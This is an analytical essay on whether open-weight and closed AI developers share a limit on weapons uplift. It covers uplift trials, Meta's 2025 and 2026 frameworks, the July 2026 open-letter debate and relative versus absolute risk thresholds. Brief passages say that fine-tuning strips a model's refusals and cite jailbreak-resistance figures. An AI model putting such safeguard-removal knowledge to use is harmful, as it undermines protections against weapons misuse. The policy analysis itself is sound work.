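# Weapons uplift as a shared limit for open and closed AI developers

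## Open weights, closed models and weapons uplift

Developers release large AI models in two main ways. Some publish the trained model itself, called an open-weight model, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Others keep the model on computers they control and offer access to it as a service, which makes it a closed model. The two groups disagree about most limits on release, but many on both sides say that a developer should hold back a model that would seriously help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a major cyberattack. It is unclear whether they mean the same thing by this.

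### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

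People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how much the developers share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

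Every request to a closed model goes through a service the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests and answers, keep logs, check who its customers are, suspend accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run and fine-tune it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do. The downloaded model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train that behavior away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that small, apparently harmless changes can also weaken a model's safeguards without anyone noticing.

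Publication is also permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users but won't remove the copies people already have. A corrected version protects only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. So a developer that waits too long loses time but can still publish, while one that publishes too early cannot undo the mistake.

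In practice the contrast is slightly less stark. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Open models soon match the abilities of closed ones. Mozilla puts the average lag between the best closed and the best open models at about four months. For cyber capabilities, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI Security Institute. If those figures are roughly right, a closed developer that holds back a dangerous capability delays its wider availability by a few months, unless open developers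 hold it back too. This is the main practical reason to care whether the two groups share a limit.

### Uplift is a comparison between people

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose researchers give 200 volunteers a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Half use a search engine, and 30 of those 100 finish. The other half use the search engine and the model, and 45 finish. The uplift on this task is 15 extra finishers per 100 people.

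One can also express it as a ratio, which is what Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend:

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it)

Here U is 45/30, or 1.5, and a value of 1 would mean that the model made no difference. The ratio lets researchers compare tasks that they score in different ways, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 2 finishers per 100 to 10 gives U = 5, which sounds far more alarming than 1.5, though it adds only 8 finishers per 100, compared with 15 in the first example. If nobody finishes without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. In a small trial, one volunteer who finished by luck would be enough to trigger this warning. Even with 100 people in each group, results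 of 30 and 45 are compatible with a true gain of anything from about 2 to about 28 finishers per 100.

Suppose that the same model takes a written exam on the subject and answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. That score is equally compatible with 45 finishers in the second group and with 31. The volunteers might have been able to find the same answers with a search engine, or the facts might never have been the hard part. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) note that written benchmarks miss the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands and leave open whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model and then use it. A model with mediocre marks could also produce a lot of uplift if it were good at the one step where most people get stuck.

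For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to include a third condition, in which the AI attempts the task without a human. If the AI succeeds alone, people in the assisted group may just be passing on its work, and their lack of skill is no longer much of a barrier.

As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, researchers who study human performance use "uplift" for any measurable gain from AI, whether or not it is dangerous. "Weapons uplift" is a narrower and more dangerous case. No one can ethically run a trial on a real weapon, so researchers use stand-in tasks like the one above, and someone then has to judge how well the results apply to real weapons.

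### Three kinds of weapon and the capability threshold

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone releases deliberately to cause disease or death. The fear is that a model could supply expertise that most would-be attackers lack. If the agent is contagious, the harm could spread far beyond the place of release.

Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to injure or kill. The fear about expertise is much the same as for biological weapons, but chemicals do not multiply and spread from person to person as some pathogens do. Developers usually group both under "CBRN", which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

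A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. Developers worry most about attacks on critical infrastructure. Cyber is an awkward fit with the other two because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers.

Developers publish safety frameworks that state which such dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies now have them. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must do something different. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, describes a decision in two steps. The developer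 first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. Meta's example of such an ability was PhD-level proficiency in biology. If the model has such an ability, the developer then asks whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough to go ahead.

That second step is much easier to pass for a closed developer, which can add filters and account checks and keep selling the model. Most of these measures stop working once someone downloads the model, so Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should set more cautious thresholds for the same capability. Two companies could therefore put the same threshold in their frameworks and still face quite different choices when a model reaches it.

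### The case for openness and the case for restriction

People who favour open weights tend to start with the control they give users. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla says they could never have rented what they needed. Larger organisations that run a model themselves can keep sensitive data in-house and avoid depending on a single supplier. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, made similar points in its 2024 report on open models, and added that published weights bring less wealthy groups into AI research and reduce the market power of a few large developers.

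Supporters of open weights also argue that openness improves safety. Some research into what happens inside a model requires the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims far more thoroughly when they have them. A closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. Supporters also argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, makes this argument about cybersecurity. On this view, restriction is itself dangerous because it leaves a critical technology with a few companies that everyone else has to trust.

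Supporters of restriction can accept much of the case for open weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that the company has never advocated banning them. The objection is to publishing the weights of models that could give real help with a weapon. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot watch for an attack in preparation, cut off the attacker or withdraw the model. It is also not obvious that wide access favours defence. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might make it quick to turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting a population against that virus would take years even if everything went well. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and using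 the results to decide whether openness adds to the risk.

(Some people have accused Anthropic of wanting a ban in order to protect its business, which Amodei denies. Plenty of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run, so commercial interest is a poor guide to who is right.)

The main question is whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may well differ from one weapon to another. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days, though not every customer will install it. No health service can vaccinate a country that quickly. Direct evidence is scarce, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says researchers do not yet know how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)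 says some models might enable serious misuse if developers published the weights, even with safeguards, while others might hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed.

It is therefore sensible to judge each model by what it can do. A limit on weapons uplift is one way to do this that neither side has to reject on principle, since advocates of openness can accept it as a narrow exception and advocates of restriction as the minimum.

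### Four questions for a shared limit

Applying the limit is harder than accepting it. Suppose two developers have promised not to publish any model that gives serious weapons uplift, which both define as at least ten more people in 100 finishing a stand-in task. They test equally capable new models on the same task. With a search engine alone, 30 people in 100 finish. With the best open-weight model already on the internet, 43 finish, and with either new model, 45 finish.

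The first developer compares its model with the search engine, finds 15 extra finishers and keeps the weights private. The second considers marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing tools. It compares its model with the one anybody can already download, finds 2 extra finishers and publishes the weights. Both developers have kept their promises, but the first developer's restraint has achieved little because the public can now download an equally capable model.

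These two disagreed about a single detail. A shared limit has to settle at least four:

1. Which capability? Helping a novice to make a known chemical weapon is a different matter from helping an expert to design a new biological one, and a model might manage one long before the other.
2. Compared with what? The choice of baseline was enough to separate the two developers above, who agreed on everything else.
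3. Measured how? A written test and a trial with volunteers can give different verdicts on the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made similar-sounding commitments on dangerous uplift but assessed them with methods too different to compare.
4. With what consequence? One developer may withhold the weights for good, while another gives selected users access first and decides about the weights later. A closed developer may add safeguards and put the model on sale as planned.

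## Which developers have accepted a weapons limit, and in what words

Very few public statements answer all four of these questions, and some answer none. One way to sort them is to ask what each would oblige a developer to do if its next model turned out to be dangerous. From strongest to weakest, there are four kinds:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability and promises to withhold a model that has it. Meta (2025) made a clear promise of this kind in its *Frontier AI Framework*, and softened it fourteen months later.
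2. The developer promises only that its model won't add much to what people can already get. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025.
3. The signatories or speakers admit that open weights carry risks, but name no level of danger at which weights should stay private. The July 2026 open letter on Microsoft's website belongs here. On a strict reading, so does the reply from Anthropic.
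4. The speaker argues against limiting what models can do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took this position on cyber capabilities in August 2026, though he was more careful about biology.

Meta is the most useful case, because a promise to withhold weights means most when it comes from a developer that would otherwise publish them. Meta built its reputation in AI on open weights, and it has taken almost every position on the list at different times.

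### Zuckerberg's first answer

In April 2024, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, Mark Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would withhold a model if its capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg didn't give one, and said the real question was which bad behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate once a model showed them.

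That test is reasonable for a closed model, but Patel pointed out that anyone who downloads an open model's weights can undo the mitigation by fine-tuning. He asked about a model that could look at a failed culture of a dangerous virus and explain what had gone wrong. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards, but he worried at least as much about one institution having far stronger AI than everyone else. He compared the situation to software security, where open code lets many people look for flaws, and when someone finds one, banks and hospitals can all install the same fix.

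Patel then asked what would happen if bioweapons weren't like that. Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything was like that. He suggested that developers could try to leave certain knowledge out of training, but that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody had other AI to counter them. He accepted in principle that a limit might exist and took seriously the possibility that it might be in biology, but he did not say what a model would have to be able to do to reach it.

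### Meta's two frameworks

Meta's February 2025 framework specified much of what Zuckerberg had left open. Meta wrote it in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI developers that it had signed in May 2024. Meta started from six catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the capabilities that might cause them.

Three of the six were cyber outcomes:

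- an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a well-defended corporate network
- automated discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
- widespread economic damage from automated fraud

The other three were chemical and biological:

- known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill
- high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, in the hands of skilled people
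- high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities, again in the hands of skilled people

For each outcome Meta described one or more "threat scenarios", each an essential part of the route to the catastrophe. It then sorted models into three levels of risk according to how much they would help somebody carry out a scenario. In April 2026 Meta revised the levels in a second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The two versions compare as follows:

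| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a scenario. **Release.** | Relevant abilities, but no substantial contribution to any scenario. **Deploy.** |
| High | Significant uplift towards a scenario, but not enough to enable it. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. **Deploy with mitigations** that bring the risk down to moderate. |
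| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. **Stop development.** | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. **Develop with mitigations**, and only while catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels. |

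The rule for high-risk models in the 2025 version is the plainest weapons limit that Meta has published. Meta said it would not release such a model externally at all, so the rule covered more than the release of weights. Only a core research team would have access while Meta looked for ways to reduce the risk.

Under the rule for critical models, Meta would pause development if a model appeared to enable a scenario, then look for other barriers between that scenario and the actual catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, and the model could drop to the high level. Development would stay paused only if Meta found no other barrier, and then only until it had adequate safeguards.

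Meta also defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Under a literal reading of that definition, no model can cross the line once an equally capable one is available elsewhere. If a rival had already published a model that would take a novice through the whole scenario, a Meta model with the same ability would not uniquely enable it.

The high level did not require uniqueness, so Meta might still have had to withhold the second model. But this level also depended on what else was available, because Meta defined an uplift study as one in which the control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. In the earlier example of the two developers, this definition matches the second developer's comparison, with the best existing open-weight model, which gave an uplift of 2 finishers in 100 rather than 15. Even this promise to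 withhold was therefore partly the weaker promise not to exceed what already exists.

Meta's framework had other weaknesses. It set no figure for "significant uplift", because Meta thought the science of evaluation too immature to support one, and it left the final judgement to senior managers. Meta also said it would weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical level, which is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal to release high-risk models. The glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, although the introduction also covered models that matched them. The framework might therefore not have covered a dangerous model slightly behind a competitor's.

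In his next public remark on the subject, a letter of 30 July 2025 titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This sounded like a retreat, since a year earlier he had called open source necessary for a positive AI future (Fortune, 2025). But he named no weapon or capability, so the remark was much vaguer than the framework already in force.

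Meta's April 2026 version made the limit easier to reach but weakened the required response. A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Many more models could meet that description than could uniquely enable an attack. The response changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

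The second change is smaller than the new labels suggest, because the 2025 rules also allowed Meta to add safeguards to a high-risk model, reclassify it as moderate and release it. But Meta did give up a clear default. An outsider could have quoted "Do not release" to the company, but would find it much harder to win an argument about whether mitigations are sufficient.

The new version does not state that the weights of a high-risk model must stay private, but its rules on testing may have that effect. If Meta plans to publish weights, it must consider attackers who can retrain the model, and it must train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. Safeguards for an open release would have to withstand such attackers. If Meta applies these rules strictly, a high-risk model would have great difficulty qualifying for open release, though it might qualify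 as a closed service.

It is hard to judge from Meta's biological example how strictly the company will apply them. Meta requires strong evidence that a high-risk model's safeguards resist attack. Its example of acceptable evidence is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% when someone uses known methods of getting round the safeguards. A model could meet those figures while giving unsafe answers to 20% of the plain questions and 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may ask for more where a model's abilities or the type of release increase the risk. The published example is still rather undemanding, and it measures refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

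Meta's cyber thresholds are more concrete. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it before running harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off an alert, or an agent built on it exploits a critical flaw in popular software. The rating does not depend on whether another company's model could do the same.

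Meta also changed what counts as a new danger. In 2025 an outcome qualified only if nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools. The 2026 version adds that those tools exclude general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release no longer takes an outcome off the list. Yet Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, with existing AI models in the control group. The baseline for choosing which catastrophes to worry about is now a world without such AI, and the baseline for measuring uplift is still a world with it. (The same revision added loss of control as a third area of risk.)

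### The case against withholding

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, four months after the revision, Zuckerberg argued that withholding capabilities, as a weapons limit would do, was not the long-term answer. He wrote that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost any system, but that if everybody had the same ability, people would use it to find and repair flaws, and systems would end up safer than they are now. He expected defenders to stay ahead because they would have more computing power to run the same models, and in some cases better models.

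He was less confident about the short term. He proposed that leading developers commit engineers to help the government secure critical infrastructure and give it partly trained versions of new models to review. Early review would give officials a head start on finding flaws, and he hoped it would not meaningfully delay anyone else's access. The proposal makes sense only if there is a dangerous period before defenders catch up, and a temporary limit on publishing weights would be another way to get through that period.

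Zuckerberg called for more humility about biological and chemical weapons because there are few precedents to learn from. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, reports that he also wants policy on biological risk to focus on physical production, not the spread of knowledge. That is an argument against relying on limits to what models can explain, but not a statement that Meta would publish a model however much it helped someone make a pathogen.

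The essay and the framework are hard to reconcile on cyberattacks. The framework requires effective safeguards before the release of a model that can carry out serious attacks, but by the essay's argument, the same ability is a reason to distribute the model widely. The framework is better evidence of what Meta has agreed to do, because it sets out tests and names the people who decide. But Zuckerberg controls the company and would presumably have some say if the two conflicted.

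His personal views could matter less now that, as Patience reports, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether the company follows them. Patience points out that the real test will come when Meta considers releasing a frontier model.

Meta's releases since then have not settled the matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September the company would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open and withheld a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons. "Security" might refer to weapons uplift but could equally mean something else, so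 this is weak evidence that Meta applied a weapons limit.

### The open letter of July 2026

Most other developers of open weights joined the debate with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. It was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of "distillation", which here means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

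American developers had also seen US export controls force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The software developer Simon Willison thought this made the signatories' concern reasonable. His *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios gives the leading role to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

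The first version of the letter, which Nvidia hosts on its website, had twenty-five signatories. Five were model developers (Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral and Reflection), and three were larger technology companies that publish some models (IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia). The others included Hugging Face, which hosts open models; Arena, which ranks models; the computer maker Dell; the Linux Foundation; Mozilla; three investors (Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator); and the advocacy group American Innovators Network. The remaining eight were companies that use or sell software (Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx).

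Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but added their names over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The longer list on Microsoft's site also includes Amazon, SpaceX, Cohere, EleutherAI and Interconnects AI, researcher Nathan Lambert's publication.

Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who aren't tied to one supplier. The signatories discuss danger in a few sentences. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then say that prohibiting open weights is not the right response, and move on to the needs of cyber defenders.

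The letter's signatories don't mention biology, chemistry or weapons of any kind. The omission is significant because their case for arming defenders doesn't obviously carry over from software to disease, where defence is much slower. They also name no capability, in cyber or any other field, at which a developer should keep weights private.

The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models but don't say when a restriction would stop being premature. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is compatible with a weapons limit if a convincing test result is enough to demonstrate a harm, but not if someone must suffer the harm first, because a weapons limit is meant to prevent it. The signatories may well have differed about which they meant.

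So a signature shows very little about whether an organisation accepts a weapons limit. Meta signed while its framework was in force, and OpenAI signed although it has its own capability thresholds. The signatures of Mistral, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Reflection show that they oppose broad restrictions on open weights, but not what any of them would do with a model that gave real help with a pathogen.

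The absence of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes open models, is also weak evidence of their positions. The letter appeals for American leadership, so a Chinese company would have been out of place in it. One Chinese developer, Z.AI, has helped write a risk framework that goes further than the letter by recommending more cautious thresholds for open weights than for closed ones.

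### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He denied that the company wanted a ban on open-weight models, and argued that a ban aimed at American businesses would do little for safety because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He worried most about authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States, whether or not they published it. His second concern was misuse for cyber and biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems.

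Amodei proposed tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The first two concerned China. He thought mandatory testing was "close to a consensus". He cited the Trump administration's move towards it and recent industry proposals that would cover the most capable models, open or closed and from any country, while exempting weaker ones built by start-ups and universities.

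Neither Amodei nor the signatories want to prohibit open weights as a category, and both accept that publication is irreversible. Amodei also agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses at least, increase competition. Both would use targeted laws against improper copying of closed models, though the signatories focus more on defending distillation as an ordinary technique and Amodei on stopping its abuse.

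The signatories and Amodei disagree about who has to show what, and when. The signatories expect a wide community of researchers to examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop better safeguards. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and he wants tests to settle such questions before release. The timing matters because nobody can withdraw the weights if outside researchers discover, a week after publication, that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon.

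Developers also agree less about testing than Amodei suggests. The signatories welcome "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" as something openness makes possible, but do not ask governments to require it. Zuckerberg would let the government review models during training, which, as Patience notes, he prefers to fixed review periods before release. A developer could support any one of these arrangements and still object to the others.

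Amodei also does not say what should happen when a model fails his proposed test. He calls models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good, which implies that the others are not, and it would be strange to require a test and then ignore the result. But he gives no level of uplift at which weights should stay private, and he leaves open whether new training methods could make some dangerous models safe to publish. He therefore comes close to endorsing a weapons limit without stating one. Even if every signatory of the letter accepted his testing plan, they would still have to agree on what level of uplift counts as failing.

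### Commercial motives

Both sides have money at stake. A free competitor of nearly the same quality is bad for Anthropic's business, and Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of acting on that interest. Amodei concedes that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, so his opposition to it counts in his favour here. Mandatory testing could still help Anthropic, because a failed test would usually hurt an open developer more than a closed one.

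Meta's position is almost the reverse. It earns its money from advertising ($59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land), so it loses little by giving away a model that competitors would have to sell. Patience adds that Meta saves the cost of running the model when customers run it on their own machines. Openness also has drawbacks for Meta, which loses the record of how people use the model and lets rivals learn from it. When Patel asked Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 whether he would open-source a model that had cost $10 billion, assuming it was completely safe, he answered, "As long as it's helping us".

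Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August 2026 and on 10 August promised an open-weight version. Meta is unlikely to have learned anything decisive about the model's dangers in those five days, which suggests that weapons uplift was not what had kept the model closed. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. None of this shows that the model was unsafe to publish.

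Since everyone has a motive, it is more informative to compare how much each statement would restrict the people who made it. OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing the letter, which is a request to the government and obliges no signatory to publish a model. Amodei's testing requirement would bind his own company, though it would burden some competitors more. Meta's 2025 promise was potentially the most restrictive, since it would have kept a high-risk model from every outside customer. But when Meta made it, by its own account, the catastrophes on its list did not reflect what its models could do, and such a promise is easiest to make when a developer has no model to withhold.

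## Absolute limits and limits relative to what is already available

How much a promise restricts a developer also depends on whether the limit moves when other developers publish. An absolute limit depends only on what the model itself can do, while a relative limit depends on how much the model adds to what people can already get. If s is a model's score on a test of dangerous ability, the two rules are:

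- Absolute limit: publish only if s ≤ A, where A is a fixed score.
- Relative limit: publish only if s − b ≤ d, where b is the score of the baseline (often the best model already available) and d is the largest increase the developer will accept.

Older industries use both absolute and relative limits, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, however dangerous other aircraft are. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

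A developer that promises "no serious uplift" could be setting either an absolute limit or one relative to what is already available, because uplift is always a comparison and the limit depends on the comparison group. Suppose a developer promises that its model will help no more than 10 extra people in 100 to finish a stand-in task, compared with people who have only a search engine. If 30 in 100 finish with the search engine, the promise sets a fixed limit of 40, whatever other companies publish. If the comparison group may also use any existing model, the limit rises whenever somebody publishes a better one.

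Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call these pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline might be the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline applied.

### When the two limits disagree

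Suppose a new model scores 60 on a danger test and the best published model scores 58. An absolute limit of 55 would forbid the new model's release, but a relative limit that allows an increase of up to 3 points would permit it, because the increase is only 2.

A relative limit can be stricter than an absolute one. If the best published model scored 30 and the new one scored 50, the absolute limit would allow release and the relative limit would forbid it. A relative limit mainly restrains a developer that is far ahead of what is already available, and it lets one that is slightly behind publish almost anything.

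In the original example, somebody has already broken the absolute limit by publishing a model that scores 58. A supporter of the relative limit would say that withholding the new model denies attackers 2 points but also keeps a useful tool from everyone else. A supporter of the absolute limit would say that one bad release doesn't excuse another. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* takes the second view and compares AI developers to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, using the example of a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month.

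The comparison is only partly fair. A second laboratory like that would roughly double the danger, but a second open-weight model usually adds less because an attacker can already use the first. It may still add some danger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that two models with slightly different strengths could do more harm together than either could alone.

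### The marginal-risk framework

The relative view owes a great deal to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought that much of the argument about open models lacked a comparison. An open model might give accurate information about a pathogen, for example, but so might the internet. They proposed six steps for finding a model's marginal risk, and tried them on the use of AI to find software flaws automatically:

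1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they might be individual hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software, and some companies paid outsiders to report flaws.
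4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Language models could help defenders too, and Google was already using them to explain what suspicious files did.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would actually use them.

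They concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That may well no longer hold, since the assumptions in step 6 depend on what models can do. The same steps gave a very different answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent, so the framework does not always favour open release. Open models could produce images of specific people, users could easily get round the safeguards, and people had already suffered harm.

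Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They concluded that those six had not, on their own, demonstrated extra risk from open models, but this does not show that there was none.

The framework helps a developer assess risk but is not enough to set a limit. Kapoor and colleagues did not say how large an increase in risk was too large, and they allowed several baselines, including closed models and hypothetical ones. They also acknowledged that their method did not weigh risks against benefits, could not cover unforeseen dangers, and would not by itself get companies to coordinate.

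The idea nevertheless spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, but this consensus did not settle what the baseline should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already noted that it was often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and whether a company should count its own models or only its competitors'. It also recommended stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

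By October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's baseline included available open-weight models. Amazon's included "existing tools", which might or might not mean other models. (Moonshot has also used a relative limit, for cyber capability.)

Anthropic and OpenAI instead said they might relax their safeguards if another developer's model passed one of their thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had reserved a similar exception for an "extreme emergency", but a 2024 revision made it much broader. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to remain more protective than the other developer, and to go ahead only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions,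 the exception can make a fixed threshold relative once a competitor crosses it.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such an exception reliably. A company would have to establish that the competitor's model was as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. The first two judgements should be easier when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can test it. The third remains hard, and commercial pressure gives a company a reason to be optimistic about it.

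### How small increases add up

Suppose the best available model scores 58 and ten developers then publish one model each, with every model scoring 2 points more than the last. Every release passes a relative limit of 3 points, but together they raise the best available score by 20 points, to 78. If the limit is d points per release, n releases can raise the best score by n × d, so ten releases could have raised it by 30 points under the 3-point limit.

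The danger may not rise evenly with the score. At some score between 58 and 78, novices might begin to succeed at a step they had always failed. Each developer would see only a 2-point difference from the previous model.

Measurement error makes this worse. If each developer overrates the previous model by 2 points, an apparent increase of 2 points is really 4, and ten such releases add 40 points.

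Each release also changes what the next developer may release. If the best published model scores 58, a model that scores 62 fails the relative limit, but it passes once someone publishes a model that scores 60. A calculation of only the direct harm from the 60-point model omits this effect, which could easily be more serious.

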